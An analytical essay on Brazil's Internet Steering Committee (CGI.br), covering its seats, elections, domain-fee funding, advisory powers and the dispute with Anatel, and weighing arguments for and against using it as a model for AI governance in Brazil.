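# Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) as a model for AI governance

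## How CGI.br is composed, funded and empowered

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, from its Portuguese name) has set strategic guidelines for the internet in Brazil since 1995. Government officials, companies, civil society groups and academics share its 21 seats, an arrangement known as multistakeholder governance. CGI.br's supporters see it as a model for other countries and, more recently, for the oversight of artificial intelligence.

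CGI.br has asked for a modest role in AI governance. In a technical note on PL 6237/2025, the federal government's bill to determine which public bodies would govern AI, CGI.br (2026) asked for a place on an advisory committee that the bill would create. It did not ask to regulate AI. It does not regulate the internet either, if regulating means giving orders and fining those who disobey, and much of the argument about applying its model to AI depends on that fact.

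### Who sits on the committee

Ministers created CGI.br by joint ordinance on 31 May 1995 and chose its members for the first eight years. In April 2003, through Casa Civil's *Portaria 739* (the Casa Civil is the office of the president's chief of staff), they told the committee to propose a new governance model by late May. That September, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the decree that still governs the committee, the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (2003). The decree allocates the seats as follows.

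| Seats | Who holds them | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Federal bodies: the science ministry (which coordinates the committee), the Casa Civil, the ministries of communications, defence, development and planning, the telecoms regulator Anatel, and the research council CNPq | Each body |
| 1 | The national forum of state secretaries for science and technology | The forum's board |
| 1 | An expert of recognised knowledge of the internet | The science ministry |
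| 4 | Business | Business associations, by election |
| 4 | The "third sector", meaning non-profit organisations | Non-profit organisations, by election |
| 3 | The scientific and technological community | Scientific and technological bodies, by election |

Nine seats therefore belong to government, eleven to elected members and one to the expert. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre o Projeto de Lei nº 4.557/2024* (2025) describes all the non-government members as elected, but a ministry picks the expert. If that seat is counted on the government's side, the elected members have a majority of one, which they can use only if they all vote together, including groups as different as telecoms operators and digital rights organisations.

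Organisations, not individual internet users, vote in these elections. An association must have existed legally for at least two years to vote, and it votes openly. Business elects four members in separate contests, one each for internet access and content providers, telecoms infrastructure providers, hardware and software makers, and business users of the internet. Non-profits hold a single contest in which each organisation can vote for up to four candidates, and the top four win seats. The scientific community elects three members in the same way. Ties are broken by a second round, then by age in favour of the older candidate, then by lot. Members serve three-year terms without a salary and can stand again.

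The government still has a role in the elections. Three ministers formally appoint the winners, as they did in Casa Civil's *Portaria Interministerial nº 453, de 14 de setembro de 2004* (2004), and the same three offices write the detailed electoral rules, most recently in June 2026. Bucco (2026) reports in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br* that a seven-person commission runs the 2026 election and needs two thirds of its members to agree on any decision. The full committee hears appeals, and members standing for re-election must stay out of decisions about the election. The commission consists of three government representatives, the ministry-appointed expert and three senior staff, none of whom holds an elected seat. This is a sensible guard against candidates overseeing their own election, but it leaves the oversight to officials and employees.

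### How it reaches decisions

Decree 4.829 contains no voting rule. The committee writes its own internal rules, and in its monthly meetings it works by general agreement.

CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026) records in detail a meeting that illustrates how the committee works. Eighteen members discussed a staff paper on blocking, the practice of making a website or app unreachable from Brazil. Renata Mielli, who represents the science ministry and coordinates the committee, invited comments. Henrique Faulhaber of the business sector soon raised the hardest issue, "dynamic" blocks, which several public bodies including Anatel carry out together. He warned that using them against disinformation would be less clear-cut than using them against piracy. Others asked for smaller changes. One member wanted the paper to call blocking an "exceptional measure", and a technical director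 asked that customers be told why a site is blocked. Anatel's representative on the committee replied to Faulhaber that the agency blocks only on court orders or specific federal instructions. Another member then asked that the paper recommend that blocks have a basis in law. Members postponed the discussion of disinformation. Mielli asked whether everyone accepted the rest, and they approved it unanimously.

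The coordinator, in other words, keeps amending the text until nobody objects, and at least on this occasion the topic most likely to divide the room left the text. The method gives each sector something close to a veto. It also means that a unanimous CGI.br position may be silent on exactly the point that people most wanted settled. (Whether participation of this kind works well in general is a matter for the critics, whose case comes later.)

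### NIC.br and the money

CGI.br deliberates and leaves the operational work to NIC.br, a private non-profit body. In 2005 the committee made NIC.br responsible for running the .br domain registry and carrying out the committee's decisions. According to its *Relatório Anual 2025*, NIC.br now runs the registry (Registro.br), the exchange points where Brazilian networks swap traffic, a security incident centre that handled 548,734 reported incidents in 2025, a statistics centre, and an observatory that collects evidence on AI. CGI.br's members elect NIC.br's seven-person board, three of whom must come from the government side of the committee.

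Owners of .br addresses supply much of the money. A name costs R$40 a year, and btw.media's *NIC.br and the price of Brazil's internet commons* found 5,791,980 of them on the register on 3 July 2026. In April 2025, when the total was 5.41 million, Neves (2025), the NIC.br director in charge of the registry, counted 3.41 million holders, 59% of them individuals. Registration brought in R$101 million in 2015 and R$189.8 million in 2024, by NIC.br's own figures. For 2025 btw.media took the following from the published accounts:

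- registration revenue of R$193.6 million
- total revenue of R$384.8 million
- a surplus of R$105.8 million
- total assets of about R$1.2 billion

Domain fees make up roughly half of NIC.br's income, and the organisation takes in far more than it spends. In December 2025, CGI.br (2026) approved a spending plan of R$35.83 million for the committee's own work in 2026, which is only about 9% of NIC.br's 2025 revenue and a third of that year's surplus. The largest item, R$6.7 million, pays for members to take part in events. Another R$6.05 million supports partner projects, and R$1.12 million pays for the committee's own meetings.

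Few public advisory bodies have their own income, as CGI.br does. It does not have to ask the treasury for money each year, and it can commission its own research. But it has this income because it controls .br domain names, which people need and will pay for.

### Three kinds of power

Article 1 of the decree lists everything CGI.br may do. The committee can run a technical resource and issue guidelines and recommendations, but it cannot bind third parties or punish them for disobeying. People often conflate these powers when they say that CGI.br "governs" the internet.

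CGI.br has real control over technical resources. It sets guidelines for registering .br names and allocating IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the network, and adopts the procedures needed to manage both by international standards. Article 10 allows a public body or a private non-profit to do the daily work, and NIC.br does this work. Anyone who wants a .com.br address has to accept the registry's terms, and the registry can cancel a name. But the registry has this leverage only over those who want names or IP addresses from it, so it has little over a foreign platform that uses a .com address.

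The second power takes up most of the list. The committee may establish "strategic guidelines" on the use and development of the internet, propose research programmes, recommend technical standards for security, and coordinate proposals for rules about internet activities. It uses this power often. On 17 September 2026 it published 46 guidelines for regulating social networks, according to Brasil de Fato's *Comitê Gestor da Internet publica diretriz para regular redes sociais* (2026). *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil* (Jeronymo, 2026) reported that less than three months later the committee was calling regulation urgent and complaining that Brazil lacked rules allowing the state to name a regulator to supervise the platforms. CGI.br had to appeal to the state because it could not enforce the guidelines itself.

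The closest the decree comes to giving the committee power to bind or punish is a clause that lets it "deliberate" on any question about internet services that someone refers to it. The Portuguese verb *deliberar* can mean to decide as well as to discuss, so the clause could be read generously as a power to rule. But the decree includes no fines, no inspections, no power to demand documents, and no duty on any outsider to comply. The committee also seems to think it lacks such power. At the June 2026 meeting, Mielli suggested that the paper on blocking state near the top that CGI.br does not apply blocks. The Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights and duties, adds a useful right to be consulted, but no power to command.

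The best-known use of the guideline power is a resolution from 2009, which Brazilians often call the decalogue. *Neutralidade da Rede no Brasil* (2023) treats it as the start of the country's efforts to regulate net neutrality, its sixth principle. In brief, the ten principles are:

1. **Freedom, privacy and human rights:** these should guide the use of the internet.
2. **Democratic and collaborative governance:** all sectors of society take part, in the open.
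3. **Universality:** everyone should have access.
4. **Diversity:** the internet should respect and preserve cultural differences.
5. **Innovation:** governance should encourage new technologies and new ways to use them.
6. **Neutrality of the network:** only technical and ethical reasons can justify filtering or favouring traffic.
7. **Non-liability of the network:** action against unlawful conduct should target the people responsible, and leave the means of access and transport alone.
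8. **Functionality, security and stability:** technical measures should follow international standards and good practice.
9. **Standardisation and interoperability:** open standards let anyone build on the network.
10. **Legal and regulatory environment:** the law should preserve the internet as a space for collaboration.

None of these carries a penalty. Several of the ideas became legally binding only when Congress passed the Marco Civil, and CGI.br says the principles served as a basis for that law.

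### The dispute over Anatel

Since late 2024, some members of Congress have wanted to place CGI.br under Anatel, the telecoms regulator. The deputy Silas Câmara introduced the main proposal in November of that year. *PL 4557/2024* (Câmara, 2024) would make CGI.br subordinate to Anatel and Anatel's representative its coordinator. Anatel would also take over the domain registry, and could run it directly or through a non-profit.

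Câmara's bill would barely change the number of seats. The committee would have 22 members: eight from federal bodies, one from each house of Congress, and four each from business, science and the third sector. The state secretaries and the expert would lose their places. The bill's other changes are larger. It drops the election rules and leaves the method of selection to later regulation, and Anatel would have a year to complete the procedures for choosing members. Nobody could serve a second term. The bill also removes the power to set strategic guidelines, the first item in the 2003 decree, from the committee's list of tasks.

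Câmara argues that the present committee's legal nature is ill-defined, part NGO, part association and part notary's office, because a "simple decree" created it rather than a law. The deputy believes such an important structure should not depend on an instrument that the next government can change. Câmara adds that CGI.br does not regularly account for its revenue to any supervising body. In the same document, the deputy concedes that the committee has done its job satisfactorily and praises the registry's technical competence.

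In its reply of April 2025, CGI.br protested that nobody had consulted it and pointed out that Anatel already has a seat on the committee. It also defended the international practice of having separate organisations deal with telecoms infrastructure and with names, numbers and protocols. On accountability, it cited its published minutes and NIC.br's published accounts. In ABES's *Manifesto do Setor de TI sobre o PL 4557/2024* (2025), technology industry groups called the bill unconstitutional because a member of Congress may not initiate a reorganisation of the executive branch. The National Human Rights Council (CNDH) opposed the bill as a threat to democratic governance of the internet in its *Nota Pública em defesa da governança democrática da Internet* (2025).

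Câmara seems to be only partly right about the accounts. NIC.br does disclose them, and the auditors gave it a clean opinion in Ernst & Young's *Relatório do auditor independente sobre as demonstrações financeiras* in April 2026. But the auditors report to NIC.br's own board and directors, and at least one of the three people who signed the fiscal council's opinion, Beatriz Barbosa, also sits on CGI.br. This falls short of supervision by an outside authority. Câmara's point about the decree is even stronger. A president could change the committee's composition without a vote in Congress, and CGI.br's reply that the model is stable does not address this. But this doesn't mean that Anatel should be in charge, since a law could just as well establish the existing committee and leave it independent.

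LACNIC, the body that distributes IP addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, has named two other bills before Congress, PL 2877/2025 and PLP 153/2025, that would subordinate CGI.br to Anatel, as Câmara's would.

Anatel has meanwhile acted on its own. In early April 2025 its board approved the repeal of Norma 4, a 1995 rule on using the telecoms network for internet access, and CGI.br (2025) took up the matter later that month. The rule treated an internet connection as a service distinct from the telecoms it runs on. That distinction is a good part of the case for having a separate committee, so repealing the rule may matter more in the long run than a bill that might never pass. None of this had changed the committee's structure by June 2026. Anatel's representative still attended as an ordinary member, and the government was preparing elections for the same business, non-profit and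 scientific seats.

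## The case for carrying the model over to AI

People who want to apply CGI.br's experience to AI make three different proposals, which are often confused. The most modest is to use the committee's ten principles from 2009 as a starting point for AI principles. Renata Mielli, the committee's coordinator, has tried this publicly and thinks most of them fit. CGI.br itself asks for a seat in the system that Brazil sets up to govern AI. The most ambitious proposal, which has few explicit defenders, is to create a new AI body modeled on CGI.br. Someone could think the ten principles are useless for AI and still want CGI.br involved in governing it, so an argument for one proposal may offer little support for the others.

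Much of their appeal comes from a complaint about who gets heard when Brazil writes rules for AI. In a University of Brasília dissertation on the Senate's AI committee, Ana Luiza de Oliveira Gomes found a marked gender gap (26.9% women) and the exclusion of vulnerable groups, including Indigenous people, Black people, workers and artists. Gomes concluded that the process lacked democratic legitimacy. Juan Manuel García, in *De la Red a los algoritmos*, reports a similar imbalance in an earlier commission that worked on a unified bill, where companies supplied a large share of the speeches and written submissions.

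A body like CGI.br, with guaranteed seats for civil society and academics, would be only a partial remedy. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026) lists 20 members present, six of them women, and the committee's governing decree reserves no seat for any of the groups Gomes names.

### Reusing the ten principles

Mielli compared the ten principles with the needs of AI on 25 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. The transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) gives her judgements, which come to this:

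| Judgement | Principles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over | Freedom, privacy and human rights; democratic and collaborative governance; universality; diversity; standardisation and interoperability; legal and regulatory environment | The same perspective suits AI. Universality would mean sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and interoperability would apply between models |
| Needs additions | Functionality, security and stability | AI must also be safe, trustworthy and ethical, which brings in privacy and data protection |
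| Does not carry over | Neutrality of the network | It concerns telecoms infrastructure, and AI is not neutral |
| Does not carry over | Non-liability of the network | With AI, the task is to work out who in the chain is responsible |
| Missing from the ten | Transparency and explainability | The internet's protocols are open, and AI systems are not |

Innovation did not come up, although CGI.br's members argued about it at length when they turned to the AI bill a few months later.

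Transparency, the missing item, matters most to Mielli. Engineers built the internet's protocols collaboratively and in the open, so CGI.br had little reason to demand transparency in its 2009 principles. But outsiders usually can't see how a company trained its AI model. Without that information, Mielli argued, they can't assess the model's effects on society or check that the company meets its other duties, such as fairness and accountability.

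The six principles that carry over are general enough to fit almost any democratic country's declaration on technology, and AI already has many such declarations. García cites a 2019 comparison of more than 80 AI ethics documents. The documents already agreed on transparency, fairness, responsibility and privacy, but differed on how to put them into practice. Roxana Radu, another speaker at the forum, made a better argument for looking to the internet. She said that people in internet governance have spent 30 years building their values into technical standards, policy and law, and that AI governance has not reached that stage. But Brazil's best example is network neutrality, which went from a CGI.br principle to a legal duty, and Mielli thinks neutrality does not transfer to AI.

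Sandrine Elmi Hersi of ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator, was not ready to give up on neutrality. She told the session that her agency was studying how far the duty not to discriminate could extend to AI. One of its concerns is whether smaller developers can get the data, computing power and energy they need. Another is that chatbots may favour sources that are already dominant, because they give a single answer where a search engine would offer hundreds of pages.

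I don't think this contradicts Mielli's view. A network can carry all traffic alike, but a chatbot has to choose what goes into its answer, so the rule for network operators can't apply to it. A regulator could still forbid the chatbot's owner from favouring its business partners, which is the concern that led to neutrality rules.

Mielli's point about liability is well supported, because Brazil has been narrowing that protection even for the internet. In June 2025 the Supreme Court adopted a new reading of Article 19 of the Marco Civil, which limits when platforms are liable for what their users post. NIC.br then asked the court to apply the new reading only to providers with a high degree of interference, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 14 de novembro de 2025* (2025). A company whose AI system writes the text would have trouble claiming that it only transmits messages.

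### A seat for CGI.br

CGI.br made AI one of its priorities for 2024 to 2027. In November 2025 it took a position on PL 2338/2023, the general AI bill that the Senate had passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. Its *Nota Pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) supported regulating AI and called the bill a starting point that needed improvement. The committee wanted to keep the bill's risk categories and transparency rules, and asked for duties that would not hold back small developers and research institutions. It welcomed the choice of the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) to coordinate the SIA, the national system of AI regulation and governance that the bill would create. CGI.br offered to collaborate but asked for no powers or seat of its own.

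Admirers of the committee's methods have good evidence in the minutes of that meeting. Alexandre Freire of Anatel feared that a very detailed law would drive away investment. Cristiane Rauen, from the development ministry, wanted more emphasis on support for Brazilian industry, while Rafael Evangelista, from the scientific community, warned against implying that regulation stifles innovation. Henrique Faulhaber, a business member, objected that the Chamber was working on a new, unpublished version. Mielli had the text revised so that it backed regulating AI without endorsing the bill. Freire then drafted a paragraph on how the ANPD should respect the powers of other regulators, including his own agency, and the members approved the note. So a regulator with an interest in the outcome wrote wording that civil society members could accept, although the result was fairly general.

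At its meeting of 23 January 2026, the committee agreed on three more texts. In CGI.br's *Nota Pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026), it asked the Chamber to allow enough time between the new version's publication and the final vote for all sectors to study it and respond. It also renewed its offer to help, but described itself as a multistakeholder space for governing the internet and did not claim a similar role for AI.

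CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 27 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) records that Mielli decided not to publish the most detailed text, on PL 2338/2023, because members disagreed about parts of it. Faulhaber wanted Article 13, which prohibits AI systems whose risks are excessive, to cover only their "operational use" and not their development or implementation. Two third-sector members, Bianca Kremer and Beatriz Barbosa, replied that this would weaken the protection of rights. The committee had agreed on a seat for itself in one meeting, but a month later it was still discussing what AI developers should be free to build.

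In its technical note on PL 6237/2025, CGI.br asks for a seat on the bill's advisory body, the Committee on AI Regulation and Innovation (CRIA). It supports the request by comparing CRIA's five tasks with work that CGI.br and NIC.br already do.

| CRIA's task | What CGI.br offers |
|---|---|
| Provide input for AI policies | Surveys on technology use, including AI, by NIC.br's statistics centre (Cetic.br), and NIC.br's Brazilian AI Observatory (OBIA) |
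| Suggest actions to other SIA members, and advise them on technical and scientific matters (two tasks that CGI.br treats together) | Guidelines on the internet, contributions to laws on internet rights, data protection and children online, and research by NIC.br's centres |
| Hold meetings, events and debates to inform decisions | The yearly Brazilian Internet Forum, which draws thousands of people, and seminars on AI, privacy, infrastructure and children |
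| Spread knowledge about AI to the public | A school of internet governance, a youth programme and short courses, with AI on the syllabus |

The strongest argument is that CGI.br already gathers evidence on AI through OBIA, which tracks the progress and effects of AI projects in Brazil and publishes indicators on how people and organisations use the technology. OBIA is also part of the federal government's AI plan, which lists it under support for regulation and governance. A new committee would need years to build something similar. CGI.br could also have cited the AI research centres it helps fund, which Mielli mentioned at the January meeting.

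The case is weaker for CGI.br's advisory role. The laws CGI.br names deal with the internet and personal data, and its experience with AI legislation is recent. Faulhaber told the January meeting that the committee's AI working group had done little in the past year. Mielli conceded that the group had met only a few times, but said the full committee had been discussing the bill for a year.

CGI.br connects its internet work to AI by pointing out that AI developers depend on the internet for training data and access to users. That dependence alone doesn't justify giving CGI.br a role in AI governance, just as developers' dependence on electricity wouldn't justify putting the grid operator on an AI committee.

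Even if CGI.br's tasks matched CRIA's five perfectly, that wouldn't show that it belongs on CRIA in particular, because PL 6237/2025 gives the same five tasks to CECIA, a separate committee of scientists and experts. Demi Getschko, CGI.br's expert member, wanted it to join both. Unlike CECIA, CRIA would bring together representatives of civil society, the productive sectors and people affected by AI. CGI.br has nine government seats, and the organisations that elect its other members could apply to join CRIA themselves. The note doesn't explain whom CGI.br would represent there. CRIA could also use OBIA's data without having CGI.br as a member, just as governments use official statistics without putting statisticians on every committee.

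CGI.br has a better argument, which it mentions only in the note's introduction. It already has a seat on the National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy (CNPD), which advises the ANPD, and NIC.br has a cooperation agreement with the agency. Both bills would give the ANPD a large role in AI regulation. A seat on CRIA would extend this existing arrangement and have little downside, since CRIA only gives advice.

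The idea has broad support inside the committee. Mielli, Evangelista, Getschko and Rauen spoke in favour of it in January. Faulhaber opposed the detailed note on PL 2338/2023 but was happy for a more general one to stress CGI.br's importance. Laura Schertel, a guest from the Brazilian Institute of Education, Development and Research (IDP), saw a different role for CGI.br, calling its contribution fundamental to a centre for algorithmic transparency that the science ministry was considering.

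### The record in lawmaking

CGI.br's claim to be a useful adviser depends largely on its past influence. In the technical note, it cites the Marco Civil and says its privacy seminar, held since 2010, hosted the first discussions of the data protection law that Congress passed in 2018.

The claim about the Marco Civil is plausible, since the ten principles came five years before the law and both deal with net neutrality and the liability of intermediaries. It is harder to say how much of the final text came from CGI.br. The claim about data protection is weaker, because hosting a debate does not necessarily shape its result, and eight years passed between the first seminar and the law.

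Two workshops the committee held in October 2025 are a more recent and better example of what it can do. They covered how websites should check users' ages, a question raised by the ECA Digital, that year's law on protecting children online. The Justice Ministry, the ANPD, UNESCO and non-profits came in the morning, and the platforms and the child-safety group SaferNet came in the afternoon. Roblox said it already verified ages, and TikTok said it used several methods, including biometrics and identity documents. Kelli Angelini, a CGI.br adviser, told the November meeting that the platforms had been less defensive than in other forums. She also said that the ministry and the ANPD had both praised NIC.br's engineers for raising technical points that seldom came up elsewhere. CGI.br then drew on the workshops in a submission to the ministry, arguing among other things that age checks should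 not reveal who the user is.

Angelini was describing her own organisation's event, so her account warrants some caution. But an AI regulator could use this kind of help. Companies know things about their systems that officials don't, and they may talk more freely to a body that can't fine them.

The timing is less favourable with AI than it was with the Marco Civil. CGI.br issued its November note on the AI bill eleven months after the Senate had voted. In January, Getschko reminded his colleagues that the ten principles had come after long experience with the internet and that people admired them for their restraint. He advised against rushing into technical detail. This is good advice for a committee that wants to keep its reputation, but Congress may not wait. Still, the bill has moved slowly enough to leave the committee some time. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 12ª Reunião da CCS* (2026)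 lists a public hearing on it as late as 3 August 2026.

### A new committee on CGI.br's pattern

García comes closest to making a general argument for copying CGI.br's design. With support from LACNIC's leaders programme, he reviewed the literature on multistakeholder governance and examined AI bills in Brazil, Chile and Colombia. He also interviewed two unnamed people, one from the group that advises the UN on the Internet Governance Forum and one from civil society.

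According to García, CGI.br's three strengths are its elections, its own income and its habit of working by consensus. He thinks elections make the committee more legitimate and give the sectors outside government a real presence in its decisions. He also credits the model with influence abroad. Brazil drew on it in 2014 when hosting NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo where governments, companies, civil society and engineers agreed on principles for governing the internet.

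He contrasts this with the way Latin American governments wrote their first AI strategies. The governments invited comments but rarely entered into a dialogue, gave people little time, and did not explain which suggestions they had used or why. His civil society interviewee said that participation becomes a performance if nobody can trace what happened to a contribution. CGI.br's detailed minutes are a decent answer to this complaint. The November minutes, for example, show which member asked for which change to the AI note and what happened to each request.

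The study gives reason to take the model seriously, but it doesn't test whether the model works. García bases his account of CGI.br mainly on earlier scholarship, and he doesn't compare its decisions with those of a body without elections or its own income. He also doesn't propose a CGI.br for AI. His recommendations concern inclusion, openness and regional cooperation, such as shared templates for assessing the effects of AI on rights, and he warns against copying the internet's arrangements uncritically. Of the three strengths, the income would be the hardest to reproduce, because an AI committee would have no domain names to sell.

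A more concrete proposal came out of a seminar in São Paulo in August 2025, which NIC.br's observatory organised with the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), the University of São Paulo and a UNESCO-backed research centre in Slovenia. *Takeaways from the São Paulo Seminar on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Pita Costa, Crnko et al., 2025) calls for a National Council for AI Governance. Two of its eleven authors, Luiz Costa and Alexandre Barbosa, work at NIC.br, though all eleven write in a personal capacity. CEBRI released the proposal in April 2026 as *The São Paulo Charter on Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

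The council would be permanent, multistakeholder and purely advisory. It would give evidence-based guidance, look for gaps and overlaps between regulators, and bring together ministries, regulators, companies, academics and civil society. The proposal calls it unrealistic to expect such a council to coordinate regulation directly, and it leaves a central technical role to the ANPD. Its eight principles include transparency, explainability and responsibility along the whole AI value chain, which fill the gaps Mielli found in CGI.br's ten.

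This resembles CGI.br in spirit, but the paper doesn't name CGI.br as its model. It also doesn't mention elections or an independent income, which set CGI.br apart from an ordinary advisory council. PL 6237/2025 already provides for an ordinary advisory council, CRIA.

CGI.br has considered extending its model to other institutions, though for digital markets rather than AI. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 22 de maio de 2026* (2026) describes a draft note on a bill that would give Cade, the competition authority, new powers over large platforms. CGI.br's staff proposed giving Cade a multistakeholder advisory council based on CGI.br's principles. The council would suggest priorities, evaluate Cade's work and recommend which companies should face special obligations. The draft also called for safeguards so that Cade could not simply ignore the council's advice. Barbosa argued that spreading this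 way of making decisions to other institutions was part of CGI.br's mission.

Others were less attached to CGI.br's own model. Mozart Tenório of Anatel preferred the ANPD's advisory council, which he considered more modern, and Faulhaber also thought it a good example. Mielli wanted the note to make clear that CGI.br was not claiming the role for itself, and she also suggested citing the ANPD's council as a possible reference.

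## The case against, and the replies

Most objections to using CGI.br as a model for AI governance are objections to multistakeholder governance in general. They concern global bodies, mainly the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names. *Brazil's approach to multistakeholderism*, by Kimberly Anastácio, is an exception because it is a case study of participation inside CGI.br. A national committee avoids some of the general objections but has a few problems of its own.

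### No single resource to organise around

García, who is sympathetic to the internet's approach to governance, raises what may be the hardest problem. He builds on the internet governance scholars Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis, who describe multistakeholder governance as a family of arrangements that differ in who takes part and in how procedural rules divide authority among participants. García argues that AI has no single technical resource like the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into network addresses. Without one, he says, it is hard to establish a central institution like the one ICANN became after 1998, and scattered forums multiply instead.

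García makes this point about AI governance everywhere, but it applies especially to CGI.br. Domain names must be unique, so two companies can't have the same .com.br address, and somebody has to keep a single list that the rest of the internet consults. Whoever keeps the list can charge for entries and remove people who break the terms. The registry can enforce its fees and terms without a court, because an address that isn't on the list doesn't work. Groups that disagree on other issues still want the list to be accurate.

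An AI model does not have to be registered with anyone to work. A company can train one abroad and offer it to Brazilians through a website without asking CGI.br for anything.

An AI governance body might find another source for the money and authority that CGI.br gets from .br. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) records two ideas from the Chamber's hearings on PL 2338/2023: public computing infrastructure for startups and small companies, and a conformity seal for AI systems. A body that allocated public computing power could attach conditions to it. But it would first have to find the money to build the infrastructure, and the largest companies have their own data centres. A seal could bring in fees, but companies could ignore it unless a law required it, in which case the authority would come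 from the law.

AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, may offer a closer parallel. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols, spoke at the same 2025 IGF session as Mielli and said that protocols for communication between agents could help establish which agent is responsible for what. If banks and public services refused to deal with agents that had no verifiable identity, somebody would have to issue the identities, a job much like running a registry. This is speculative, and such a scheme might simply reuse domain names.

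The best reply is that cooperation came before the money. Anastácio traces CGI.br back to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, when NGOs, the academic network, companies and the government worked together to connect the conference to the internet. The committee followed three years later, and it left the registry to FAPESP, São Paulo's research foundation, until it set up NIC.br. However, the groups that cooperated in 1992 did have a concrete job to do together.

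The objection applies mainly to creating a new AI committee. It applies little to CGI.br's actual request for a seat on CRIA, because a seat needs no new source of income.

### Why AI companies would take part

William Drake and Alejandro Pisanty, two veterans of internet governance, spoke at the same IGF session. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Drake doubted that American and Chinese companies would "join an AI engineering task force and hum their support" for voluntary standards. (Engineers who write internet standards gauge agreement by asking the room to hum.) Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves, sit down with their customers and possible competitors, and help pay for the arrangement.

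Drake and Pisanty both argued from history. Drake said governments agreed on rules for radio because transmitters interfere with one another, and on telecoms standards because networks had to carry each other's traffic. He couldn't see which parts of AI absolutely require that sort of coordination, and he warned against assuming that there is demand for international rules just because the technology and the problems exist. In mid-2025, he also thought talk of safety had given way to talk of innovation and investment. Pisanty recalled that domain name companies joined talks with civil society and engineers because they feared strong competition rules from the US government.

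Two other speakers suggested motives AI companies might have. Cerf said that a company that could have to pay for harm has a reason to adopt careful standards. A speaker from the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, said that AI companies depend on the web both to build their tools and to distribute them, so impoverishing it would hurt them too. The liability argument is stronger, because a healthy web benefits every AI company and each may prefer to leave the upkeep to its rivals.

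Drake's and Pisanty's point is mainly about international governance, and it is much weaker within one country. Brazil doesn't need OpenAI's consent to pass a law. There is also real demand for rules, since the Senate has already passed a bill. Companies do participate. *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024) lists Microsoft, IBM, banks, insurers and telecoms companies among those that sent written comments to the commission of jurists that prepared the Senate's bill in 2022.

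But they turned up because a legislature was writing rules. The platforms that came to CGI.br's workshops on age checks also had a new law to comply with. This fits Pisanty's account of the domain name companies, and it suggests that a national committee can get AI companies to take part when somebody with legal power backs it. CGI.br can't punish anyone, so it can't supply that pressure itself. Companies that attend may still refuse to accept limits, and may come to weaken the rules.

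### Who gets heard

A committee can give every sector a seat and still let some have much more influence. Anastácio looked for this imbalance inside CGI.br in a study written around 2015 for Harvard's Berkman Center. Anastácio read documents and press reports from 2003 onwards and interviewed seven people, including elected members from business, civil society and the scientific community, and a scholar with no role on the committee.

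The interviews revealed several weaknesses:

- **Civil society's voters:** any non-profit could register, whether or not it worked on the internet. Some joined only for the election and then lost interest, so the winners might not represent the groups active on internet issues.
- **The scientific community's voters:** only sixteen institutions registered in 2013, most of them technical. A social scientist found this electorate too technical, while the member it had elected thought the committee's scientific members weren't technical enough.
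- **Accountability:** members reported back through mailing lists and occasional meetings, but nothing obliged them to. The social scientist wasn't on the scientific member's list.
- **Closed meetings:** the civil society member and the outside scholar saw no good reason for them. A business member said the meetings were mostly administrative, and another member feared that opening them would move the real decisions to coffee breaks and phone calls.

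All the interviewees praised making decisions by consensus, and Anastácio's overall verdict is favourable. But the study also concludes that CGI.br was still struggling to give every group the means to influence decisions.

The study is more than ten years old, and its seven interviews, mostly with insiders, can't establish who has influence. That would require following particular decisions to see whose wording survived, which CGI.br's recent minutes now make possible. The minutes also partly answer the complaint about closed meetings, but they don't address the problem of uninvolved voters. Associations must be at least two years old to vote, which keeps out groups created for the election but not established ones with no interest in the internet.

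Brazil's debates on AI law show who takes part without fixed seats, and are a useful comparison with CGI.br, where seats are fixed. García and Venturini counted the participants in the work of the commission of jurists, which held twelve panels of hearings and an international seminar and received 103 written submissions. Rodrigues and colleagues made a similar count for eleven of the Chamber's hearings in 2025.

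| | Business | Civil society | Academic and technical | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written submissions to the jurists, 2022 | 35% | 18% | 12% | 6% | 29% (individuals) |
| The jurists' hearings, 2022 | 30% | 21% | 41% | 8% | – |
| Chamber hearings, 2025 | 33% | 22% | 15% | 28% | – |
| Seats on CGI.br | 19% | 19% | 14% | 43% | 5% (the expert) |

Academics were the largest group at the jurists' hearings. García's later summary omits this and stresses the weight of business. The jurists chose whom to invite to the hearings, but anyone could send written comments, and business sent almost twice as many of these as civil society. García and Venturini attribute this to money and organisation. Trade associations sent 32 of the 37 business submissions, and trade unions appear to have sent none. Open consultation therefore favours groups with more resources, which is a good argument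 for reserved seats.

Reserved seats don't seem to give civil society a larger share, however. It has 19% of the seats on CGI.br, about what it had everywhere else. Business has a much smaller share than in the hearings, and government a much larger one. CGI.br does give civil society a permanent place and a near-veto over decisions, which guests at a hearing don't have. At the Chamber's August 2025 hearing on how to structure AI governance, 57.1% of the speakers came from government, 14.3% from civil society and none from academia.

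These figures measure presence, not influence, and the categories are rough. Rodrigues and colleagues didn't check whether groups that presented themselves as civil society spoke for corporate interests. The counts also provide little information about race or region. More diverse hearings only partly solved the problem of representation. According to Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), civil society groups complained that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists and paid no attention to regional balance.

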